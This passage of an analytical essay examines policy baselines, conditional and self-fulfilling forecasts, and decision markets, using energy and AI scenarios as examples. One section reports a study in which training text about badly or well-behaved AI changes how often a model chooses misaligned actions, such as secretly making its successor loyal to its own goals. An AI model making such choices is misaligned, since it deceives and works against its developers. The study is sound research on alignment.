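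The 0.4°C between the two scenarios reflects faster technological progress as well as the extra policies. The IEA says that Current Policies generally assumes slow progress against technical barriers and Stated Policies assumes faster progress. In the opinion column *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*, Bousso (2025) criticises the 2025 version of Current Policies for its assumptions about electric cars. Electric cars' share of sales reaches 90% in China and the European Union by 2035 but stays at around 15% in countries such as the United States and India. Bousso doubts that buyers there would keep choosing petrol cars as electric ones become cheaper. Whether or not he is right, a minister who quotes 0.4°C as the benefit of carrying out announced policies is including the effect of faster technological progress. To isolate the effect of the policies, the modellers would have to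 run both sets of policies with the same technology assumptions.

People also disagree about which scenario to call "business as usual". Common Dreams' *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* (2025), a campaigners' press release, uses the term for Stated Policies and calls Current Policies a fantasy. NCEA's *the return of realism in global oil forecasts*, from a think tank that has long criticised the IEA's scenarios, calls Current Policies the "more realistic baseline". The IEA considers the phrase "business as usual" misleading for Current Policies, because clean technology is already spreading fast and would keep spreading if things carried on as usual.

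The dispute over which policies to assume is partly about oil. The IEA dropped its Current Policies scenario from its 2020 outlook and brought it back in 2025. The agency attributes the gap to turmoil in energy markets and rapid policy changes during the pandemic, but The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025) reports that the IEA dropped the scenario after campaigners complained that it understated the growth of renewables. Before the scenario returned, the US energy secretary had called the agency's modelling of peak fossil fuels "total nonsense" and threatened to withdraw American support, which makes up 14% of the agency's budget. The IEA denies giving in to pressure. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it, and a scenario can be useful whatever the motive for publishing it. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, told reporters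 that it assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so neither side can claim that the IEA considers that side's preferred scenario more likely.

Some of the most important assumptions are not about climate policy. The 2026 outlook appeared during a crisis over the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf producers ship much of their oil. According to the Institute for Energy Research's *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense*, both policy scenarios assume that ships can pass freely by the end of 2027. The institute is an advocacy group critical of the IEA's climate work, but it has little reason to invent this detail. If ships still cannot pass freely in January 2028, this assumption will have failed in both scenarios, even if every energy law is exactly as the IEA described it.

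### Pledges and targets

From 2021 to 2024 the outlook also included an Announced Pledges Scenario, in which every country met its energy and climate targets in full and on time. The IEA left it out in 2025 because many countries had not yet submitted their new targets. A baseline that assumes pledges are met can change when governments make new promises or are late in making them, even if they do nothing else differently.

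Projected warming can also depend heavily on whether the baseline includes long-term pledges. LBC's *World faces 'irrecoverable overshoot' on warming without rapid action* reports the November 2026 estimates of the Climate Action Tracker, a research project that compares government policies with the Paris Agreement. Policies now in place lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, and meeting the targets for 2030 and 2035 lowers that only to 2.6°C. If countries also keep all their long-term and net-zero pledges, the figure falls to 1.9°C. Nearly all of the reduction depends on pledges that fall due after today's ministers have left office. The 2.7°C for policies in place also differs from the IEA's 2.9°C, so readers cannot infer the number from the label "current policies".

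Backcasting starts from a goal and works back to what people would have to do to reach it. In the simplest case, suppose that incidents must fall from $E_0$ a year to $E_T$ over $T$ years by the same percentage each year. The required annual cut is

$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{E_T}{E_0}\right)^{1/T}.$$

A country needs to cut incidents by about 21% every year to go from 100 to 10 in ten years (these numbers are also invented). If it makes no progress for the first five years and keeps the same deadline, it needs to cut them by about 37% in each of the remaining five. The formula produces a rate no matter how unlikely the cuts are.

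The IEA's net-zero scenario does the same with a detailed model of the energy system. In the 2026 version, according to Down To Earth, oil and gas demand falls by about 4% a year for the next decade and then 7% a year until 2050, to a little under a quarter of today's level. The agency has kept the 2050 net-zero date in every annual update, but emissions have not fallen as earlier versions required, so peak warming has risen from just below 1.6°C in the 2024 version to about 1.7°C now. Evans notes that temperatures would stay above 1.5°C for decades.

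A series of backcasts can show how far the world is falling behind, even though no single backcast predicts where it is going. Some analysts have stopped using them for comparison. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the research institute Resources for the Future, generally leaves out scenarios that aim at 1.5°C because it found no plausible path to that target in the outlooks published in 2025.

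A backcast is also a poor baseline for estimating how much a measure reduces emissions. If the modeller removes a carbon tax from a net-zero scenario, other measures have to become stricter so that emissions still reach net zero in 2050. The tax then appears to have no effect on 2050 emissions, because the modeller fixed them in advance. The comparison can still show how the tax affects the cost of the other measures.

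### The UK's AI scenarios

AI policy has no equivalent of the IEA's annual outlook, but British officials can use the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) as a common baseline. It was published in June and describes five futures for government departments to test policies against. The futures overlap, and the office gives no probabilities for them.

The office built the first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It took five important and uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed those that contradicted themselves, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set uses six factors, each on a scale from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Separating labour displacement from adoption lets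 a scenario include widespread use of AI without mass job losses.

To keep the futures neutral, the office left out UK government policy interventions. That is sensible, since a department cannot use a scenario to test a policy the scenario already assumes. But the rule covers only the UK. In "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows, governments use trade controls more, and questions of legal liability hold back adoption. In "Augmented Growth", where AI can do most of what a remote worker does and the economy booms, allied countries agree on shared safety standards that keep systems mostly secure.

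Suppose a department uses "Augmented Growth" to test a British law on AI safety standards. If the law resembles the international standards already in the scenario, the baseline already includes part of its effect. To use invented numbers, say there would be 100 incidents without any standards and 70 with the law. If the international standards already provide half of that reduction, the scenario has 85 incidents. An official who applies the law's full 30% reduction to those 85 will report that it prevents 25.5 incidents, when it would prevent only 15.

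The amount of overlap is hard to judge. The report does not say whether the UK is one of the allies, and if it is, the scenario may already include a British decision that the office meant to exclude. The overlap is much smaller in "Take-Off", where the United States and China race and neglect safety, and cooperation is weak. A department that compared the law's results in the two scenarios would therefore overstate the law's benefits in "Augmented Growth".

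It would be better to test what the UK could add to the international standards than to delete them, because they are part of the reason systems in that future are safe enough for people to use so widely. In the scenario, checking whether countries comply remains difficult, so a department could test a British inspection programme without counting the standards twice.

### A forecast and a plan from AI Futures

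In its scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would soon become good enough at programming to speed up its own development. The group announced a later scenario, "Plan A", in *AI 2040*, which calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Plan A, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group writes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the governments had not acted.

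A forecast that assumes AI develops as fast as feasible gives an early date, which is useful to a government that wants to know how little time it might have. The 2030 date is close to such a forecast, since it assumes that neither government takes decisive action. To treat it as an unconditional forecast, one must also believe that nobody will slow development for any other reason, and the pauses of 2026 make that harder to believe.

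Plan A starts from a situation much like that in *AI 2027* and moves forward year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who worked on both scenarios, explains that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country acts as it naturally would and tries to thwart the United States when it benefits from doing so. The two governments find nearly all the advanced chips, move them to data centres that each side can inspect, and together raise a shared limit on AI capability. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

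Like a backcast, the plan starts from a desired outcome, but telling the story forward gives its writers more chances to discover that a step would fail. For example, they had to explain why China would sign. Their answer is that China fears the same dangers and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The plan tests its assumptions about American politics less. A reader commenting under the announcement objected that it seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as the group does, and that it never considers a government takeover of the AI companies.

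In Plan A, superintelligence arrives soon after 2040, a date that Astral Codex Ten says was chosen "just for narrative flow". It adds that the world should wait until 2100 if safety requires it. Because the date is not a result of the plan, the ten years between 2030 and 2040 don't measure how long the agreement would delay superintelligence. Plan A is also unsuitable as the baseline for a chip-tracking rule, because the governments in the story already track the chips.

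Some of the plan's assumptions are also easier to check than others. Inspectors could at least try to find out whether governments had located 98.5% of the chips, but nobody could verify in the same way that America had made only good choices.

### Writing a condition that a reader can check

"Assuming current AI policy continues" is too vague to check. A reader in 2030 would not know which laws it covered, whether it allowed for weak enforcement or whether it had failed when one company started checking its users' identities voluntarily. For the invented country, a better version would be:

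> The AI laws in force on 1 September 2026 stay in force, unamended, until the end of 2030. The safety agency inspects at least 40 companies a year. Parliament does not require identity checks, and no large provider introduces them voluntarily. The price of computing falls by 20% to 40% a year.

Events could prove any of those sentences false. To write a condition like this, an analyst should:

1. Give the date on which the list of policies closes. For the IEA's latest Current Policies Scenario it was August 2026.
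2. Name the laws and the governments. "No intervention" leaves open whether existing laws count and whether other countries may act.
3. Say whether each law lapses, continues or becomes stricter when it reaches its end date.
4. Replace "as likely to be carried out" with something countable, such as inspections made or power lines built.
5. List the assumptions about technology, prices and outside events, and keep them the same with and without the measure unless the measure itself would change them.
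6. Search the baseline for the measure under test, or anything close to it, and count only what the measure would add.
7. For each assumption, name a public record that would show whether it held, and the date on which to look.
8. Name the baseline after its contents, as in "laws in force, September 2026". "Business as usual" invites people to read it as a forecast.

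## When publishing the projection changes the outcome

Even a condition that readers can check may fail because somebody reads the projection and acts on it. Suppose the baseline for the invented country shows 80 serious incidents a year. A minister alarmed by that figure may introduce the identity checks that the condition rules out, and most of the incidents would not happen.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it helps to make it true, and self-defeating if publishing it helps to make it false. The sociologist Robert Merton made self-fulfilling prophecies famous in the late 1940s with the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the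 patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays at home. The mortality model will look accurate and the readmission model inaccurate, even though the readmission prediction was better for the patient.

### When a public forecast can still come true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether anyone could publish a correct forecast about people who would react to it. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) sets out their answer. Write $R(F)$ for the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes $F$. A forecast is self-consistent, meaning still correct after people have reacted to it, if

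$$R(F) = F.$$

A forecast that stays accurate after publication always exists if the reaction to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. When the forecast is a single probability, the true probability can't be below a published forecast of 0 or above a published forecast of 1. Because the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

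Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a serious AI incident this year is 0.8 if the government does nothing and 0.2 if it acts. If the government acts with probability $a(F)$ after reading the published risk $F$, the risk becomes

$$R(F) = 0.8 - 0.6\,a(F).$$

Suppose the government acts with probability equal to the published risk, so that $a(F) = F$. If a forecaster publishes 0.8, the risk without action, the government will probably act, and the risk falls to 0.32. If the forecaster publishes 0.32 instead, the government is less likely to act, and the risk is about 0.61. Only 0.5 is self-consistent, because the government then acts half the time and the risk is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

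Now suppose the government acts if and only if the published risk is above 0.5. The actual risk is then 0.2 if the forecast is above 0.5, and 0.8 otherwise. No forecast can be correct, even if the forecaster knows everything about the government.

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors, including Henshel in 1995, consider continuous reactions so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies. But the result needs only the probability of action to change continuously. This can happen even though governments usually either pass a law or don't, if nobody knows how high the risk must be before ministers act. If that threshold varies from one occasion to the next and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that $F$ exceeds it is exactly $F$, so the government acts with probability $F$, as in the first example. In the example where the government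 acts only above 0.5, everyone knows the threshold, so the probability of action jumps from 0 to 1 there.

If a government promises in advance to act once the official forecast passes 50%, the official forecaster may have no correct forecast to publish. The government can avoid this problem by promising to act after a certain number of incidents instead, because its action then doesn't depend on the forecast.

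If the jump goes the other way, a self-consistent forecast still exists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank has a 5% chance of a run when the published chance is 50% or less, and a 90% chance when the published figure is higher. Both 5% and 90% are then self-consistent. Accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to choose 5% over 90%, though the bank's customers would prefer it. In the 1980s economists studied similar cases, called sunspot equilibria, in which expectations alone can determine which of several outcomes occurs.

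### Revising the forecast until it settles

A forecaster rarely knows in advance how people will react to a projection. The obvious approach is to publish a risk estimate, observe the risk that results, and publish that figure next time. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react.

If a government's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, it acts with probability $2F - 0.5$, kept between 0 and 1. For forecasts between 0.25 and 0.75, the risk is $1.1 - 1.2F$, so 0.5 is self-consistent again. But a forecaster who starts at 0.52 moves further from 0.5 with every revision.

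| How the invented government reacts | Self-consistent forecast | Forecasts starting from 0.52 | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with probability $F$ | 0.5 | 0.52, 0.488, 0.507, 0.496 | Settles at 0.5 |
| Acts with probability $2F - 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.52, 0.476, 0.529, 0.465 | Swings widen, then alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Acts only above 0.5 | None | 0.52, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | Alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 |

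The rows differ only in how precisely the forecaster could know the threshold. With these risks, the revisions converge only if the range of possible thresholds is wider than 0.6, so a more predictable government makes the forecaster's job harder.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same process in machine learning, where a company trains a model, people react to its predictions, and the company retrains it on the new data. They call a model "performatively stable" if retraining on the data that it has itself helped to produce would leave it unchanged. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

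$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the outcomes move when the model changes by one unit. The loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions, must curve upwards at least as strongly as $\gamma$, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope can change. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition holds when a change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than the change itself. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 for the government that acts with probability $F$ and 1.2 for the one that acts with probability $2F - 0.5$. No finite $\varepsilon$ describes the government with the known threshold. When the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues show that it is not guaranteed to.

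A forecaster who revises more cautiously can do better than the table suggests. If the government acts with probability $2F - 0.5$, moving the forecast only halfway towards the latest observed risk takes it from 0.52 to 0.498 and then to 0.5002. Smaller revisions do not help when the threshold is known to be 0.5, because no forecast is then correct. For rare and serious events, revision may be useless, because each round takes another year and nobody can observe a risk of 0.5 directly.

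### Why the best score may belong to a wrong forecast

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from optimality. A model is "performatively optimal" if, of all the models the company could have published, it has the lowest expected loss after people react to it. Stable and optimal models often differ, because a forecaster can also improve a score by making the world easier to predict.

Suppose a trade association publishes the probability $F$ that its members will meet a technical target, and the members try harder when success looks likelier. Let the true probability be $R(F) = 0.575 + 0.25F$ (these invented numbers fit an example about a biased coin in Perdomo and colleagues). The self-consistent forecast is about 0.77. The expected squared error is

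$$\big(F - R(F)\big)^2 + R(F)\big(1 - R(F)\big),$$

where the first term is the forecaster's mistake and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect forecast. At 0.77 the total is about 0.179. If the association publishes 0.9, the true probability rises only to 0.8, so the forecast is ten percentage points too high. Yet the expected error falls to 0.170, because the boast has made success more certain.

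Stable and optimal models lie close together if people react only weakly and the loss curves strongly enough, but in general a stable model can be far from optimal, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out. Stability is much easier to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's stability can be tested using only the data it produces, whereas proving optimality requires knowing how people would have reacted to every alternative. A public body should also prefer the self-consistent figure because readers assume that a published probability is one the forecaster believes.

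Neither criterion measures whether an outcome is good. With the government that acts with probability $F$, the honest forecast of 0.5 leaves the risk at 0.5, while a false forecast of 1 guarantees action and cuts the risk to 0.2. Anyone who wants to prevent the incident will therefore be tempted to exaggerate. Exaggeration works only until ministers notice. They will then discount the next forecast, which changes the function $a(F)$.

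### Publishing both branches

The forecaster can avoid most of this by publishing a conditional projection, such as "The risk is 0.8 without action and 0.2 with it." These numbers are correct for all three governments, because ministers' reactions affect only how often each one applies. If ministers have a known threshold of 0.5, no single-number forecast can be correct, but they can read both numbers, act, and face the projected risk of 0.2.

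The minister can also see from the pair of projections that acting would cut the risk by 0.6. Readers with no say in the decision, such as a hospital or an insurer, still need an estimate of how likely the government is to act, but publishing any such estimate can again change the outcome.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proved when this solution is guaranteed to work. When the analyst knows only a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences, a correct conditional projection is certain to exist if and only if every route from publication to the outcome passes through the condition. Publication may change which condition comes about, but it must not affect the outcome in any other way.

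The proof shows that a projection can fail when publishing it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the condition. The diagram alone does not limit how people might react along that route, so there is always a possible reaction that contradicts whatever the forecaster publishes. Suppose the risk without government action is 0.8, but companies voluntarily tighten their safeguards whenever the published figure for that risk is above 0.7, which cuts it to 0.6. If the forecaster publishes a figure above 0.7, the correct figure is 0.6. If the forecaster publishes 0.7 or below, companies don't tighten their safeguards and the correct figure is 0.8. No figure for the "without action" branch is therefore right, even though the projection is conditional on government policy.

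A second route does not always have this result. If the companies reacted in proportion to the published figure, so that the risk without action was 0.8 minus a quarter of that figure, then publishing 0.64 would make the risk 0.64. But to find that number, the forecaster would have to know how the companies react, and conditioning was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Adding the extra route to the condition is usually better. The analyst can publish one risk for "no government action and no voluntary tightening" and another for "no government action, but companies tighten their safeguards". However, each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of projections. Ten conditions would require 1,024 projections, and the analyst could eventually check only one of them against what happened.

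How much this matters depends on the subject. Boeken and colleagues give the IPCC's temperature projections under different emissions paths as an example of a conditional forecast. A climate report can affect temperatures almost only by changing emissions or land use, so a condition that specifies both covers nearly every way the report could change the outcome. In an epidemic, people also stay at home because a projection frightens them, whether or not the government tells them to. AI is closer to an epidemic in this respect, since companies, investors, users and foreign governments can all react before the government whose policy is the condition acts. Boeken and colleagues warn that their requirement may be hard to justify in practice.

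They also assume that no hidden factor affects both the policy and the outcome. If ministers act mainly in years when secret intelligence suggests danger, the years with action will be unusually dangerous. An alarming publication could prompt action in ordinary years too, which would lower the average risk "with action" even though the policy worked no better than before.

Another option is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite researchers who forecast Covid-19 in Germany and Poland over periods so brief that new public health measures would have little time to affect the result. This suits a hospital planning next week's beds, but not a legislature deciding on a law that will take two years to pass.

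### How much publication changes what people do

To measure reflexivity, a researcher needs to compare what happened after publication with what would have happened without it. Such comparisons are rare. Even Perdomo and colleagues, who tested their theory on real credit records, simulated the borrowers' reactions using a formula they had chosen.

The mechanism by which a published projection can change the outcome is best documented for Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues report that the US Semiconductor Industry Association used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, which chip makers, investors and governments used to coordinate their plans. Gordon Moore explained that companies kept pace with the projection because everyone in the industry knew that any company that didn't would fall behind. This evidence doesn't show how much the projection sped up chip improvement, because there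 was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare with, and companies would have competed to make better chips anyway.

The Covid-19 report that Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020 is the usual example of a self-defeating projection. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no controls and people did not voluntarily change their behaviour. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home. The report plausibly influenced that decision, but ministers could also see Italian hospitals running out of beds and cases rising fast in Britain, so the timing alone cannot show the report's separate effect. Because the projection was also conditional on no voluntary changes in behaviour, people who stayed at home out of fear made the condition false without making the projection wrong.

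In prediction markets, traders bet on events and the prices serve as public probabilities. It is hard to tell whether a price affected the outcome, because prices and people respond to the same news. During the Biden–Trump debate of June 2024, Joe Biden's implied chance of withdrawing rose from about 19% to 33% on the prediction market Polymarket, and by the next day it was roughly 50%. Biden withdrew in July, after donors and party leaders had seen both the debate and the price.

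*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses an index to try to identify which price movements are likely to change behaviour. The index is higher when a movement lasts, when traders agree on its direction and when no small group dominates the trading. The price of a bet on Donald Trump winning rose by 11 percentage points after the debate, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it began. It also rose by 11 points after the attempt to assassinate him in July, and stayed there. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt, so Nechepurenko predicts a weak effect on donors and the media from the first movement and a strong effect from the second.

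That prediction is still conjecture. The index describes trading, not what donors or journalists did, and Nechepurenko had to assume how concentrated the trading was. Nechepurenko also acknowledges that earlier research found the effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated. The paper reports that the most prominent platform in the 2024 election was the least accurate, so if prices do sway people, the most influential prices may not be the most reliable.

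The evidence that *AI 2027* changed the outcome is even weaker. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, but that doesn't show he did anything differently as a result. It is also unclear which way the scenario would push a government, since an official who believed it might try to slow AI development or might conclude that the country had to reach advanced AI before its rivals. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of its influence, because accidents with the companies' own systems came first and explain the pauses well enough. Better evidence would be an internal memo that cited the scenario as a reason for a decision, or a survey of officials' plans before and after they read it.

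### When AI models train on the projections

Publication can also affect the AI systems that a projection describes. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including forecasts, research papers and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model might learn from such text that AI systems behave this way. Researchers can test this effect, unlike a report's effect on a minister, because they can train several versions of a model and vary only the text.

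In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model was far smaller than the leading commercial systems. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the training data. These documents showed AI systems facing a difficult choice and behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

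The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it served the AI at the expense of what its developers wanted. In one scenario, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team held back the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered.

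| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The experiment gives good evidence that text about AI can change how a small model answers such questions. Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to the held-back questions. The evidence that warnings make models worse is much weaker. Adding text about bad behaviour raised misaligned choices by six points on the questions it covered, but not at all on the held-back ones. Filtering lowered misaligned choices on both sets, but it removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, so the result does not isolate the effect of gloomy forecasts.

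Developers also train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added text about well-behaved AI. The model with added text about bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. But some of the harm persisted when the team added the text about bad behaviour only towards the end, so the order of training matters.

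Each version was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The team also added about 5 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, in the main stage of training, which is as much as 160,000 reports of 30,000 tokens each. These results are therefore not evidence that a single projection, or even a few hundred, would noticeably change a leading model.

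Still, an analyst who projects the behaviour of future AI systems cannot rule out this effect. A projection of misbehaviour "without new safety laws" could enter the training data of the models it describes whether or not the legislature passes such laws. The analyst could address this by adding an assumption about training data to the condition, but outsiders would struggle to check it because they would need to know what each company had trained on. A company worried about the effect of published warnings has a more direct remedy. It could add text about well-behaved AI to its training data instead of filtering out the warnings, since adding such text worked better than filtering in the experiment.

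## Asking what a measure would cause

Correct projections of the risk with and without a measure can still mislead a minister who compares them, because governments tend to adopt measures in the more dangerous years.

### Learning of a measure and adopting it

Suppose a country is equally likely to be in a dangerous world, where criminals have learned to misuse AI models, or in a calm one. The government has secret intelligence that gives it a fair idea of which world it is in, so it is more likely to adopt a safety measure in the dangerous one.

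| Invented world | Probability | Chance of adoption | Risk of serious harm without the measure | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Calm | 50% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The measure reduces the risk in both worlds. But an outsider who learns that the government has adopted it should put the probability that the world is dangerous at 80%, which makes the risk 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33. If the government has not adopted it, the world is probably calm, and the risk is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. The measure therefore appears to add 13 percentage points of risk.

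To find what the measure causes, one has to keep the chance of a dangerous world at 50% whether or not the measure is adopted. The risk is then 22.5% with the measure and 35% without it, so adopting it cuts the risk by 12.5 percentage points.

Statisticians write $P(Y \mid A)$ for the probability of an outcome $Y$ given that one learns $A$ has happened, and $P(Y \mid do(A))$ for its probability if somebody brings $A$ about and otherwise leaves the situation alone. With $w$ standing for the possible worlds,

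$$P(Y \mid A) = \sum_w P(Y \mid A, w)\,P(w \mid A), \qquad P(Y \mid do(A)) = \sum_w P(Y \mid A, w)\,P(w).$$

The two probabilities differ only in how they weight the worlds. They would be equal if the government adopted the measure equally often in both worlds. The formula for $P(Y \mid do(A))$ also assumes that the list of worlds covers everything that affects both adoption and harm, which is hard to be sure of when some of those factors are secret.

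Which number to use depends on the decision. An insurer who reads in the newspaper that the government has adopted the measure should set premiums using 0.33, because the news is a sign of danger. A minister deciding whether to adopt the measure should compare 0.225 and 0.35 or, after reading the intelligence, the two figures for the world it points to. The error can also make a measure look more effective than it is, as it would if governments passed safety rules mainly when the industry was already careful.

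### Hanson's decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson, in his 1999 talk *Decision Markets*, proposed that people bet on the consequences of decisions, such as the crime rate if a government introduces gun control. His later paper, *Decision Markets for Policy Advice*, argues that bad policy comes mainly from a lack of information, and that officials neglect ways to produce more. Betting rewards people for revealing what they know. His web page *Futarchy* notes that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. "Futarchy" is Hanson's name for a system in which voters choose the goals and betting markets are used to judge which policies would achieve them.

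To assess a proposed law, an organiser opens one market on national welfare if parliament passes the law and another on welfare if it does not. Parliament passes the law if the markets predict higher welfare with it than without it. After the vote, the organiser cancels the bets in the market whose condition did not occur and returns the money.

Such bets reward traders for estimating $P(Y \mid A)$. In the invented country, a contract that pays £1 if serious harm occurs, and is refunded if the government does not adopt the measure, is worth 33p. The matching contract, refunded if the government does adopt it, is worth 20p. A trader who believed in the measure and sold the first contract at its causal value of 22.5p would lose 10.5p on average. The prices would settle near 33p and 20p, and a government that treated the difference as the measure's effect would reject a measure that works.

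*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, makes this objection with an invented election. Whether Kim Jong-Un was still in power affected both Hillary Clinton's chance of winning and the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, so the market price linked her victory to the attack for reasons unrelated to her policies. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of Tesla's board chair firing Elon Musk. If she fired him out of hatred, she might also harm the company in other ways to reduce his wealth. Tesla's expected share price if she fired him could then be low even if his replacement would be slightly better.

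One defence is to base the decision on the prices alone, which removes the official with hidden motives. Dynomight gives a counterexample with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads and cancels the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because other people may find out how it lands. If they learn that it always lands heads, its price rises and the bet pays. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price collapses and the trader gets a refund.

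Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders first bid coin B far above coin A, but the prices were right by the close. Dynomight then designed a version in which the error can last until the decision. Each day the organiser has a 1-in-30 chance of closing the market and the same chance of revealing coin B. Half the time the market closes first, and the organiser flips coin B without anyone knowing what it is. The other half of the time the organiser reveals coin B first and flips it only if it always lands heads. The organiser flips coin B in 79.5% of cases, and it lands heads in 59% of all cases, so the contract is worth 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents.

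Choosing coin B over coin A lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But even if coin B's chance of being all heads were only 45%, it would still be worth 62 cents and beat coin A.

According to a theorem by Dynomight, changing the payouts would not help. Suppose two traders agree about everything that would happen if the market went ahead but disagree about what would happen if the organiser cancelled it. A cancelled bet returns their money, so any payout is worth the same to both. They will offer the same price, even though one has a much higher opinion of the coin, or the law.

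### How much of the objection Hanson can answer

Hanson accepts that both coin markets give biased prices. He argues that the bias arises only when information appears after traders set a price and somebody then uses that information to decide. To prevent this, he would let informed officials trade, so that the price includes their knowledge, and have the organiser announce the time of the decision just beforehand. If nobody knows when the best moment will be, the organiser can run a new market before each possible date with "wait" as one of the options.

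This answer works well for the coins but less well for the invented country, where the government's information is secret intelligence. A security official who bet on it would reveal it to anyone watching the price.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson agrees that decisions need causal estimates, so he and Dynomight differ mainly over how often the problem matters and how easily one can avoid it. He constructs a case in which market prices favor keeping a chief executive the company ought to dismiss, then many others in which prices favor the right choice, and concludes that the problem is rare. But these cases are diagrams of what traders might believe, not a sample of real decisions. The problem may be worse than average for safety policy, because governments adopt such policy in response to danger.

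Hanson also suggests making some decisions at random. A government could roll two dice and, if both showed one, toss a coin to decide whether to change the policy. The prices of bets that count only when the coin is tossed would be causal estimates, but a coin would settle one decision in 36. He thinks less would be lost by randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the system would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change.

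A reader commenting under the post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection. In the invented country they would. If the government randomly dropped 5% of its adoptions, the cases without the measure would still be mostly calm, and the observed risk without it would rise only from 0.20 to 0.21. If traders instead bet on the risk given a random rejection, the price would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. This is 17 points above the 0.33 with the measure, so the measure prevents 17 points of risk in the situations where the government would adopt it. The average is only 12.5 points, because the government tends to adopt the measure where it does most good. But such a rejection would happen only 2.5% of the time, so traders would usually tie up their money and just get it back.

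### Conditional questions in expert surveys

Sarma and colleagues address their call for conditional questions mainly to US policymakers and suggest combining forecasting with scenario planning. They expect this to need direction from senior officials, because ad hoc efforts rarely lead planners to use forecasts.

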